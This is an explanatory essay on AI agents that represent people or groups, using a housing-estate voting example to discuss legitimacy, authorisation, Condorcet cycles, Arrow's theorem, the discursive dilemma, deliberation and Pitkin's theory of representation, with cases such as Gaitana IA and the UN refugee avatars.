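# AI agents that represent groups: legitimacy, preference aggregation and coalition building

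## AI agents that speak for people, and the tests of legitimacy

An AI representative is an AI agent that states views, votes or bargains on behalf of a person or group, called its principal, that is not taking part itself. The agents covered here run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can interview someone in ordinary language, write down what that person wants and argue for it against other agents. Researchers have proposed AI representatives since the mid-2000s, and in 2025 and 2026 they began to build working versions and test them on real people. People have long asked why those who lose a vote among human representatives should accept the result as their own group's decision, and the question is more pressing when software casts the votes.

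An imaginary housing estate makes the problem concrete. Its 100 households must choose one street plan out of three, and they rank the plans like this:

| Group | Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 40 | A | B | C |
| Owners | 35 | B | C | A |
| Shopkeepers | 25 | C | A | B |

No plan is the first choice of more than half the estate, and the rankings form a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Later sections use this example with the same numbers.

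### Four arrangements

An estate that wanted help from AI could set it up in four ways, which differ mainly in who could complain of being misrepresented.

Each household could have its own agent, so that 100 agents meet. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews one person about a policy question and then speaks for that person in a discussion with other agents. If the agent gets the person's view wrong, that person knows it and can object.

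A group could instead send a single agent, such as one that speaks for all 40 households in a tenants' association. In Colombia, an AI candidate called Gaitana IA ran for Indigenous seats in the national legislature on March 8, 2026. According to Ynetnews' *AI enters politics*, Gaitana was to summarize each long bill in a few infographics, send them to a community of more than 10,000 people, sort the replies into yes and no, and vote with whichever side passed 50%. Colombian law does not allow a non-human candidate, so two people were to occupy the seat if the campaign succeeded. Gaitana lost, with under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat, as Acosta (2026) reported in *Gaitana IA*. An agent for a whole group needs some way to settle disagreement inside the group before it can vote. Under Gaitana's majority rule, the agent could vote against the wishes of nearly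 half the community it represents.

An agent can also represent a viewpoint or a type of person rather than a particular individual. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that follows a live transcript of a citizens' discussion, picks out three kinds of people whom the decision might affect, and raises their likely concerns with the participants. Its designers had seen students struggle to play such roles in an earlier assembly. In *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026), invented stakeholders debate a policy with each other, and the system reports any remaining disagreement, with the reasoning behind each position, instead of forcing a single answer. On the estate, an agent of this kind might speak for cyclists who pass through, which could improve the discussion a lot. But it has no principal, because no cyclist told it anything or can sack it. If it had a vote, whoever wrote the prompt would in effect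 be casting it.

An AI mediator helps all 100 households agree without representing any of them. The households state their own views, and the system may, for example, draft joint statements from what they wrote, as a 2024 system called the Habermas Machine does. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points out that human attention limits this process, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. Working systems mix the arrangements. In the DeepMind experiments, agents argued for their principals while a neutral "Policy Writer" agent, in effect a mediator, redrafted the policy after each round.

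### From deliberationware to working systems

Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi (2005), in *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy*, proposed software agents to support political acts such as attending conventions and voting, though their main aim was to make such applications easier to develop. Hilbert (2007), in *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory*, sketched eight futures for democracy, the most futuristic of which was "deliberationware". In this scheme, software agents would feed every citizen's opinions into one system, which would sort the arguments, find agreement and work out a common will without delegation or representation. Anthis and colleagues list deliberationware among the precursors of agent representatives, but by Hilbert's description it is closer to a mediator. Hilbert also recognized that much depends on how somebody programs the decision structure, and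 this problem remains.

Automated voting on behalf of particular people began with systems that learn a person's preferences and apply them to new choices. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, described one under way at a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes on donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, and the options were the hundreds of organisations that could take a delivery. The system modelled each voter's preferences and used the models to cast the votes. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, call this approach "virtual democracy" and note that it is limited to predicting preferences over a fixed list of options and cannot suggest a new one.

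*Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) extended the idea from donated food to politics as a whole. Every citizen would have a "voting avatar" that follows the day's debates, votes, and discusses its mistakes with its owner. Part of the attraction was that software could run voting procedures that theorists have designed but that are too complicated for human voters or need too many rounds.

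The best-known version is the one César Hidalgo proposed in *Augmented Democracy* (2019). Each citizen would train a "digital twin" on questionnaires, corrections and, if willing, traces such as reading and shopping habits, and the twin would predict that citizen's vote on every bill before parliament. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, non-binding experiments, and thought the software of the day was too poor to make competent twins. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of proposals from the 2022 presidential election. They trained models on half the participants and predicted the choices of the other half, and the best model got about 77% right. But it relied on traits such as age, education and political leaning, so it predicted what people of a certain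 type want. By 2026, agents were asking people directly, both on Habermolt, a public platform where agents deliberate for absent users, and in the DeepMind study, with 746 participants.

### Why people want it, and what worries them

The usual argument for such agents starts from low turnout. Grandi reports that only 8% of eligible citizens voted when Madrid held an online vote on renovating one of its main squares. Hidalgo adds that the city offered 30 million euros in one round on its participation site, yet only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo also cites a Chilean site that lets the public vote on Senate bills and gets a few thousand votes per bill, and concludes that people have enough ways to take part but too little time and attention to use them. That is plausible, but Grandi mentions another explanation, the "paradox of voting": a single ballot so rarely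 changes anything that casting it isn't worth the effort. An agent reduces the effort of taking part in either case. If the paradox is the real cause, however, many agents will be voting on behalf of people who never formed a view.

The boldest proposal, in Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025), is to give every citizen one agent that votes on every piece of legislation. Each owner would decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a more cautious case in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). They argue that elections carry very little information, because candidates line up on a few issues and the winner works out the rest. A proxy could vote when its owner's record is clear and ask the owner when it isn't, and ballot questions would no longer have to be yes or no. Schneier and Sanders would also let proxies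 speak for children, animals and future generations. These would be agents for a viewpoint, and would raise the problems with absent principals described above.

Another reason to have AI agents speak for people, according to Anthis and colleagues, is that some topics would take an ordinary person long training to understand, and some decisions depend on information that a company or government cannot share with the public. Their participants rated help with technical discussions as the most exciting benefit and manipulation as the greatest worry.

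Lavi acknowledges objections about populism, privacy and power. To guard against populism, Lavi proposes a constitution that swings of opinion cannot easily change, which democracies already have. The answer on privacy is weaker. Lavi says people care less about anonymity because they now broadcast their politics online, but the secret ballot exists for those who would rather keep theirs private. On power, Lavi concedes that leaders would have to build the system and then hand their own power over to it. Lavi's only reply is a version of Pascal's wager, that developing the model gives it a slight chance of adoption when it would otherwise have none.

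Schneier and Sanders worry that, because people form political convictions by arguing, proxies that argue for them could leave them with fewer convictions to represent. Low and Duys, who built Habermolt, accept in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them. Better prediction would not provide that mandate, because even a perfect forecast of a household's vote is not its vote unless the household has agreed to let it count as one.

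### Legitimacy and the appearance of it

A decision or procedure is legitimate if it gives everyone bound by it, including the losers, good reason to accept it. Suppose the estate adopts plan B. The owners need no persuading, but the 25 shopkeepers ranked B last and will have to live with it. Telling them that B is a good plan won't help, because they disagree. They might accept it because they had a fair say, under a rule they could have accepted before they knew who would win. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a literature review, sorts the legitimacy problems of automated decisions by stage: whether citizens can see and control the inputs, whether they can follow and challenge the process, and whether the outputs are good and free of discrimination.

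Perceived legitimacy is how fair or acceptable people say a procedure is, and surveys can measure it. Each of the 746 participants in the DeepMind study helped to set a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining a discussion with four agents, by sending an agent to speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They rated sending an agent about as fair as joining in person, with no significant difference between the two.

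This is decent evidence that people would put up with agents, but much weaker evidence that they should. The other parties to each discussion were invented personas, so a participant who disliked the budget had not lost to any real person. Across thousands of simulated discussions, agents told to write longer messages pulled the result their way, which nobody inside a single discussion could have noticed. People may also reject a process that is fair, since a fair vote may look rigged to those who lost it.

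Two bodies of theory help to judge when the losers' reasons are good. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Its basic lesson is that the choice of rule can change the result. On the estate, plan A wins with 40 if the households count only first choices, but plan B wins if they give two points for a first place and one for a second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever picks the rule may therefore decide which plan wins. Talmon and colleagues, in a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discuss using AI to draw out people's preferences, delegate votes and design the voting rules themselves.

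Deliberative democracy is the view that collective decisions gain legitimacy from a free and equal exchange of reasons among those affected. Its best-known theorist, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, wanted the better argument to prevail over coercion and bargaining power. On this view the estate's table is only a starting point, because a shopkeeper who hears why the tenants want A may come to rank the plans differently. As Rymon explains, deliberation ought to include everyone but has traditionally worked well only in small groups. Agents seem to offer a way round this, but they also create a problem for the theory, because the people whose minds ought to change don't take part in the discussion themselves.

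### Six tests

Neither theory has much to do with handing one's voice to somebody else. That is the business of the theory of representation, for which Hanna Pitkin's work is the usual starting point. Taken together, the three suggest six tests for any system of AI representatives:

1. Authorisation: the people represented have given the agent its standing to speak for them, by an act or rule they recognise.
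2. Fidelity: the agent's statements and votes closely match what its principal would have said and done.
3. Equal influence: no member counts for more because of a stronger model, a cleverer prompt or a longer message.
4. A defensible aggregation rule: a fixed procedure turns the positions into one outcome, and its designers can justify it to people who would have won under a different one.
5. Exchange of reasons: positions meet arguments from the others affected, and can change in response.
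6. Accountability: the people represented can demand reasons from the agent, and can correct, sanction or dismiss it.

Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets a similar standard for governments that use AI to summarise public comments: fidelity to what people said, preservation of disagreement, traceability to the evidence, contestability, and a clear link to decisions. It omits authorisation, which is reasonable because software that summarises comments does not vote for anyone. The six tests can conflict. For example, an agent that sticks rigidly to what its principal said last week does well on fidelity but cannot change its position in response to an argument.

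### One decision, from interview to ratification

Suppose the estate gives every household an agent. It must first settle whether it is deciding as one body or as three separate groups on the same street, because its members' rankings may not contain a single view to represent. The households then authorise the agents. A general meeting might vote to allow them, and each household would tell its agent what to seek, what it may concede and what it must not. One shopkeeper, for example, rules out any plan that removes the loading bay. The agent interviews the shopkeeper, records the ranking C, A, B with the reasons for it, and shows the record to the shopkeeper to check. A mistake is easy to fix at this point and gets harder to fix at each later stage.

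The estate should also settle its aggregation rule before the agents start talking, because the rule will affect what they say to each other. If first choices decide the result, plan A is ahead, and the owners' agents have good reason to seek the shopkeepers' support. If points decide it, plan B is ahead, and the owners' agents do better to leave things as they are.

Then the agents debate. A tenant's agent gives a reason for plan A that the shopkeeper never considered, and the shopkeeper's agent either has permission to compromise or has to go back and ask. The debate soon turns into bargaining. The owners' and shopkeepers' agents, together representing 60 households, could settle on plan C, which both groups prefer to A. Before anyone relies on that deal, someone should check whether one side's agents prevailed because they ran on a better model or had more aggressive instructions.

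The draft agreement goes back to all 100 households for ratification, a vote to accept or reject it. They can read what each agent conceded on their behalf. If they reject the draft, either the agents negotiate again with new instructions, or the households dismiss the agents and negotiate in person.

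## Whether a group has a single view to represent

Suppose the estate sends a single agent to the city council, and an official asks it which street plan the estate wants. The agent has interviewed all 100 households and recorded every ranking correctly, but it has no good answer. The tenants and shopkeepers, 65 households, prefer A to B. The tenants and owners, 75 households, prefer B to C. One person with those two preferences would also prefer A to C, but the owners and shopkeepers, 60 households, prefer C to A.

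The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles like this one in 1785. The estate has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Whichever plan the estate's agent names, a majority would rather have another. An agent for a single household doesn't have this problem, because every household has a favourite plan that its agent can argue for.

An agent could mislead the council without lying. If the official asks only whether the estate prefers C to A, the true answer is yes, and C looks like the popular choice. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also choose the street plan. Suppose the council votes between two plans and then sets the winner against the third. If it starts with A against B, the final winner is C. If it starts with B against C, the winner is A, and if it starts with A against C, the winner is B.

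### Arrow's theorem

It is tempting to blame head-to-head voting and look for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can do everything one would want. Arrow considered rules that take everybody's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group, and set five conditions. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are:

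1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every person prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.
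5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options, even though each condition sounds mild. Head-to-head majority voting violates social ordering, as the estate example shows, and always copying one household's ranking violates non-dictatorship.

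The points rule that makes plan B the winner always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. B beats A by 110 points to 105. If six tenants move B from second place to third, B drops to 104 and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A against B. An agent using this rule would have to revise its report on A and B because of what six people think of C. Those six might have made the switch just to make A win.

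Arrow required unrestricted domain because people have to choose a rule before they know everyone's preferences. A developer who writes an agent's instructions before it has interviewed anyone is in the same position. The theorem means the developer can't build in a procedure that is sure to meet all five conditions for any group's rankings. It doesn't imply that every group is stuck in a cycle, or that groups can't decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists have moved past the early, negative reading and now study which conditions are worth giving up for which others.

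Another way around the theorem is to collect more than rankings. A ranking of A, B, C doesn't show whether a household likes B nearly as much as A or barely tolerates it. If people instead grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, a group can rank the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets versions of all five conditions rewritten for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that grading "changes the nature of voting". But the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If households have very different thresholds for "acceptable", the grades hold no more information than rankings, and a close variant of the theorem applies. An agent that talks to each household, unlike a ballot paper, could at least ask what it means by "acceptable".

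### The discursive dilemma

Agents that argue for a group also have to give its reasons, and here majorities can fail in another way. Suppose the tenants' association has a committee of three, and the landlord asks the association's agent whether a rent rise to pay for repairs is justified. All three members accept that it is justified if repairs are needed and no other funds exist, and not otherwise. They judge as follows:

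| | Repairs are needed | No other funds exist | So the rent rise is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every member of a group is consistent, the majority can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) write that in a group "it may be logically impossible to line up reasons and outcomes". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

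Under a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on whether the rise is justified, and the association opposes it. The agent can't defend this position to the landlord, because the only reasons it could give are that repairs are unnecessary or that there is money elsewhere, and a majority disagrees with each. Under a premise-based procedure, the members vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows. The agent can then explain its position fully, but two of the three members reject that position.

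List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects a different one of those premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A premise-based procedure, which derives the decision from the majority view on each premise, would still commit them to the sacrifice.

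A different counting rule won't help. List and Pettit prove that no rule can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent group view while treating all members alike and all propositions alike. The committee's table shows why. "Repairs are needed", "no other funds exist" and "the rent rise is not justified" have two supporters each. A rule that ignores who the supporters are and what the proposition is can use only the number of supporters, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group also contradicts itself, because a complete view must then hold that the rise is justified and that repairs are not needed. This theorem is related to Arrow's, but *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit's comparison of the two, stresses that neither is a trivial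 corollary of the other.

List and Pettit conclude from this that a group can be a rational agent only if it departs, at least sometimes, from simple majority voting on each proposition. A group that acts as an agent in its own right pursues purposes over time, so its judgments must fit together. They give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently answer. If a majority settles each question separately, the party may sooner or later commit itself to things that can't all be done.

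Gaitana, the AI candidate in Colombia, was to vote with the majority of its community on each bill, which is the method List and Pettit warn against. By following the majority each time, it could have supported a tax cut and a spending increase and then opposed every way of paying for them.

Each alternative takes something away from the members. A group can give somebody authority to resolve contradictions, as companies do with their directors, though shareholders can revolt. It can also require a larger majority. With k propositions to settle, accepting only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the members is enough to prevent contradictions, but with three propositions and three members that means unanimity, and the tenants' committee would have no view about anything. Or it can give some propositions priority, as the premise-based procedure does. But nothing marks a proposition as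 a premise, and people disagree about where to start. A member who is certain that the rent rise is unjustified may infer that there must be money somewhere. If the choice of which propositions come first is left to the agent's language model, that choice may also determine whether the association supports the rent rise, so the members should make it before the agent starts work.

### Riker, Mackie and the frequency of cycles

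In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from results like Arrow's that the outcome of a vote depends on the rule and the agenda as well as on what people prefer, so it is arbitrary to call that outcome the will of the people. He concluded that democracy, understood as government by the people's will, is an illusion. On this view, the estate has no will for an agent to report, accurately or not.

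Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, replies that cycles and agenda control are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter. He re-examines every serious claimed example of a cycle, including Riker's account of the origins of the American Civil War.

Newer data mostly support Mackie's claim that cycles are rare, at least in elections. All but two of the 538 US ranked-choice elections in *BallotRank* (2026) had a Condorcet winner. But of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, only about 74% had one. Some of the rest may have been ties rather than cycles, and online polls differ a lot from public elections in the number of voters and options. Still, a decision by a group of agents on a local question may resemble one of those polls more than a mayoral election.

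The number of options is a particular worry with AI because agents can write new proposals with almost no effort. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if preferences are random, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere among the options approaches certainty as their number grows. People's preferences are not random, however, and a cycle among unpopular options does no harm if some other option beats them all. Still, elections with a handful of candidates are weak evidence of how often harmful cycles would arise in a meeting where agents have drafted 50 versions of a street plan.

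In *Social Choice Defended*, a chapter of a 2014 book, John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn defend the theorems on grounds other than how often cycles occur. They argue that conditions like Arrow's are desirable and apply to many real settings, and that many critics have misread what the theorems mean. Even if cycles are rare, an agent needs to know whether its own group has one. Riker and Mackie argued mostly over past cases, where people's full rankings are hard to reconstruct, but a group agent that has interviewed everyone holds the full rankings. It needs only three head-to-head counts to find a cycle among three plans, and 1,225 for 50 plans, which a computer can do quickly. The agent should therefore check its own group instead of treating cycles as a philosophical question about democracy in general. The discursive dilemma is a separate risk, and data on how people rank candidates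 don't show how common it is.

### Whether deliberation can line up the options

If cycles are rarer than random preferences would produce, people's preferences must have some common pattern. The best-known is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in one line, the same for everybody, so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

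Suppose plan A lets the least traffic through the estate, B lets through more, and C the most. The tenants (A, B, C) and the owners (B, C, A) each like a plan less as it moves away from their favourite in either direction on this scale. The shopkeepers (C, A, B) don't fit this pattern, because they prefer both extremes to the middle. If they ranked the plans C, B, A instead, B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25. Only 16 of the 25 shopkeepers would need to switch to end the cycle, and nobody would have to change their first choice.

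In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), John Dryzek and Christian List propose that deliberation can bring about conditions like this one. People who talk an issue through may still disagree about what to do but come to agree on what the choice is about, which List calls meta-agreement. They first settle on a dimension, such as traffic, and agree where each option lies on it. Each person then ranks the options by distance from their favourite.

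The main test of the idea used deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and survey them again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared rankings before and after nine such polls, covering 13 issues. For each issue, it found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and measured the share of people whose rankings fitted. On the estate, that share is 75% (the tenants and owners), barely above two-thirds, the lowest share possible with three options and no ties.

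The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose most on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity. On average, it didn't rise on the three issues that people had long argued about, such as the future of the British monarchy. It rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 among those who knew less, so people were probably not just copying politicians they liked. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first, and the results suggest that the discussions caused most of the rise.

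I would put more weight on another of their results when it comes to agents.

On eight of the 13 issues, the Condorcet winner changed over the weekend. On those issues, an agent instructed beforehand would have argued for an option that the group no longer put first after thinking about it.

Deliberation is an imperfect way to avoid cycles. The polls measured how well rankings fitted a line, and a better fit makes cycles less likely but does not rule them out. The shopkeepers may also have a good reason for their ranking. They may think a half-open street would bring in neither passing drivers nor people out for a stroll. Persuading them to consider only traffic would remove the cycle by getting them to drop a consideration that the others hadn't thought of.

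Computer simulations give mixed results on whether deliberation makes group preferences more coherent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tends to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, objects that their model doesn't capture meta-agreement. In Sahrani's own model, participants also revise their beliefs about where the candidates stand, and this can reduce cycles. Both results depend on how the simulated people change their minds, but an AI representative with strict orders to hold its position closely resembles Rafiee Rad and Roy's biased participant.

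We also can't assume that talking to each other will change agents' views the way a weekend of discussion changes people's. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test based on a real deliberative poll from 2017 about whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from participants' first survey answers and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed, and debating didn't consistently bring them closer to the real result than having each agent reason alone. The question had only two answers, so the test couldn't involve a cycle, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that agents could deliberate for a group and produce the ranking it would have reached itself.

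### Deciding by a stated principle

Even if talking doesn't produce a single view, the estate still has to build a street. Patty and Penn accept the impossibility theorems and argue that democratic institutions are needed because of them. Since no rule satisfies every reasonable demand, governing means making trade-offs, and a legitimate government has to explain them. In their theory, a decision is legitimate if it comes with a justification based on a stated principle for comparing options, such as majority preference. They prove that for any principle, at least one choice can be justified, though not every choice can.

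If the estate chose plan A on the principle of majority preference, an owner could object that 60 households prefer C. The estate could answer that it had already rejected C in favour of B, by 75 to 25, and then B in favour of A, by 65 to 35. That doesn't make A the will of the estate, and a similar explanation would work for B or C. But this kind of explanation can't justify every choice. If all 100 households liked a plan D less than A, the estate couldn't defend D by pointing to C's victory over A, because the 60 households that prefer C to A would also prefer C to D.

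The explanation depends on the order in which the estate compared the plans. In Patty and Penn's theory, a legitimate choice is largely inseparable from the sequence of decisions that led to it. An AI representative should therefore record which options it compared, in what order and on what principle, because nobody can check the justification without it.

The theory's weak point is the principle. *The Possible Dream*, The New Rambler's review of the book, points out that the theory takes the principle as given and doesn't specify whether it should be, say, maximising wealth or following a supermajority. Patty and Penn acknowledge this in *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, comparing their theory to the Nash equilibrium in game theory, which doesn't specify what players should want either. A shopkeeper who lost under majority preference could fairly ask why the estate hadn't chosen a principle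 that gives more weight to people whose livelihoods are at stake. The households have to answer that, preferably before they know which plan each principle favours.

### What an honest group agent can say

When asked what its group wants, a group agent can truthfully report a majority view if one option beats all the others. It should include the numbers, since a split of 51 households to 49 means something different from 90 to 10. It can also report the distribution, which on the estate means the whole table of rankings. This is always accurate, and it prevents the agent from misleading people by quoting only one majority out of three. But an agent that has to vote also needs a rule that its members have accepted for turning the distribution into a vote.

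An agent can also give a reasoned position that the group reached by a stated procedure and can defend, even if few members would have put it that way themselves. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes an attempt at something similar for political parties.

The system in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* gives each lawmaker an agent tied to that lawmaker's recorded vote. A language model then combines the agents' positions into one "bridging statement", meant to express common ground while keeping as much of the party's range of views as possible. A fluent statement can make a divided party sound united, so the agent should attach the vote count. Likewise, the tenants' agent could tell the landlord that the association accepts the rent rise because majorities agree that repairs are needed and that there is no other money, but it should add that two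 of the three committee members oppose the rise.

Finally, the agent can say that no single view exists. For the estate as a whole this is the correct answer, though an agent under pressure to be helpful may avoid giving it. It also helps the council, which then knows that the choice of procedure will decide the outcome and that it should make that choice openly.

The answer changes if the estate sends three agents instead of one. All 40 tenants rank the plans A, B, C, so an agent for the tenants has a single view to report, and so do agents for the owners and the shopkeepers. The disagreement is then between the agents, where everyone can see it, rather than inside one of them. Real tenants are unlikely to be unanimous, though, so their agent would have to check their rankings for cycles before claiming to speak for them.

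## Who authorises the agent, and with what mandate

All 40 tenants rank the plans A, B, C, so their view is easy to report correctly. A property developer who wanted plan A could set up a chatbot in an evening, call it the tenants' agent and enter it in the council's consultation. The chatbot would report the tenants' ranking accurately but would have no standing to speak for them, because no tenant had asked it to.

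Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, compares this kind of problem to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can fairly feel wronged, even if they would have ordered the same furniture. The assistant lacked authorisation, and guessing the employer's taste more accurately would not have provided it.

### Granting the authority

A group that wants an agent has to decide who its members are. Suppose only 28 of the 40 tenant households have joined the tenants' association. If the association's agent claims to speak for "the tenants", it claims to represent 12 households that had no part in choosing it. The agent could avoid this by claiming to speak only for the 28 member households. The group also has to decide whether to include people who work or shop on the street but live elsewhere, since the street affects them too. The political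 theorist Andrew Rehfeld, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* surveys, argues that constituencies should not depend on where people live. But if every shop employee on the estate counted as a member, employees might outnumber tenants.

The members then have to appoint the agent. When each household appoints its own, the authorisation is clear. An agent for the whole group usually has to be chosen by vote, and some members will lose. The outvoted households haven't authorised the agent themselves, but they have joined an association whose rules let a majority appoint one, which is how most human committees get their authority. They should at least remain free to tell the council they disagree. Even if the council or the landlord pays for the software, neither gains a right to appoint the agent.

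The members also decide what the agent may do. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi distinguishes three parts of political presence: attending, having a voice, and having a vote. An agent may have one of these powers without the others, and bargaining adds a fourth, the power to commit the members to a deal. The tenants might let their agent attend meetings and answer questions about the street, but forbid it to discuss the rent or agree to anything.

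Finally, the authority needs an end date, because Slater argues that a group runs its own affairs only if it keeps doing so over time. Members must also know something about what they are approving, because people can hardly be responsible for decisions they know nothing about. For the street plan, the authority could lapse once the estate has chosen. A standing agent's authority would need regular renewal. It would arguably also need a fresh vote whenever the developer replaces the underlying language model, since households that tested and approved the old agent haven't approved the new one, even if it has the same name.

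### Pitkin's four views

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) starts from the idea that representing people means making them "present again". Pitkin then distinguishes four views of what that involves, each with its own test for judging a representative.

On the formalistic view, all that matters is how a representative got its position and whether the people it represents can punish it. An agent that the tenants elected and can switch off meets both conditions even if it argues their case badly.

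On the descriptive view, a good representative resembles the people it represents. An AI agent doesn't live on the estate or pay rent, so it can resemble the tenants only in what it says. Most technical work on AI representatives tries to improve this kind of likeness. Political scientist Henry Farrell's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* (Programmable Mutter) suggests why it appeals to engineers. Advocates of descriptive representation have long compared a good assembly to a map drawn to scale, and software engineers' work involves making simplified models of complicated things. But a map only gives information and, as Pitkin pointed out, a representative of this kind isn't acting for anyone, so it needs no authorisation and is accountable to nobody.

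A symbolic representative stands for a group as a flag stands for a country, and the test is whether the group accepts it. A tenants' agent with a friendly voice could pass this test without getting the tenants anything. The satisfaction ratings in the DeepMind study measure something close to that acceptance.

The substantive view, which Pitkin favoured, concerns what the representative does. The representative must act in the interest of the people it represents and respond to their wishes, so that they have no cause to object to what it does in their name. If the shopkeepers' agent wins plan C by giving up the loading bay, it fails by this standard, even if the shopkeepers appointed it properly.

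Pitkin never fully explained how the four views fit together, and AI makes it easier for a representative to satisfy one without the others. A person would normally have to meet 40 households to describe their opinions accurately, but the developer's chatbot can do it using only their data.

### Representation without a principal

Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that somebody makes to an audience, which accepts or rejects it. Like some other later theorists, he doesn't start with a principal. The claim has five parts, all of which are present in the case of the developer's chatbot. The developer is the maker, and the chatbot is the subject, which the developer puts forward as the tenants' representative. The object is a picture of the tenants, perhaps as a united group that wants a quiet street. The referent is the 40 households themselves, who may not recognise themselves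 in that picture. The audience is the council. Saward thinks these claims partly create the groups they describe, so a chatbot that keeps talking about "what tenants want" might change how the tenants see themselves.

Under Rehfeld's simpler general theory, someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes how this happens outside formal politics. An audience may treat a person's statements as the group's own, consider them a credible source on what the group values, rely on them to learn what the group wants, or invite them to stand in for the group. The group itself does not have to do anything, so on these accounts the chatbot becomes the tenants' representative as soon as council officials start treating it as one.

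This account describes well how an agent could gain power, but it doesn't justify that power. Salkin says that an audience's recognition is not authorisation. The account also shows that the council could stop the developer. The tenants may never hear about the chatbot, but the council can ask who appointed it and refuse to listen if there is no answer.

### The refugee avatars

In May 2025 the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research presented two talking video avatars. "Ask Amina" plays a refugee from Sudan living in Chad's Metche camp, and "Ask Abdalla" plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that many of the refugees there fled. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* records a conversation in which Amina described fleeing its hometown in June 2023 and trying to keep its children safe.

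According to *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), the researchers gave the avatars several dozen surveys and reports about refugees and combatants, and a similar amount of cultural material such as religious texts, local news and social media posts. When someone asks a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and a language model writes a likely answer for the avatar to speak. The avatar Amina correctly answered 16 of 20 questions from four surveys outside that material. *Ask Amina*, an attendee's account of the launch workshop, objects to calling the avatars "agents" because they had no goals, plans or memory.

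No refugee appointed the avatar Amina. The researchers claimed that it represents refugees, and they intended that claim for aid workers. Albrecht suggests that Amina's quick answers could help make a case to donors about which population needs aid first. Its answers could then affect who gets food, which goes beyond giving information.

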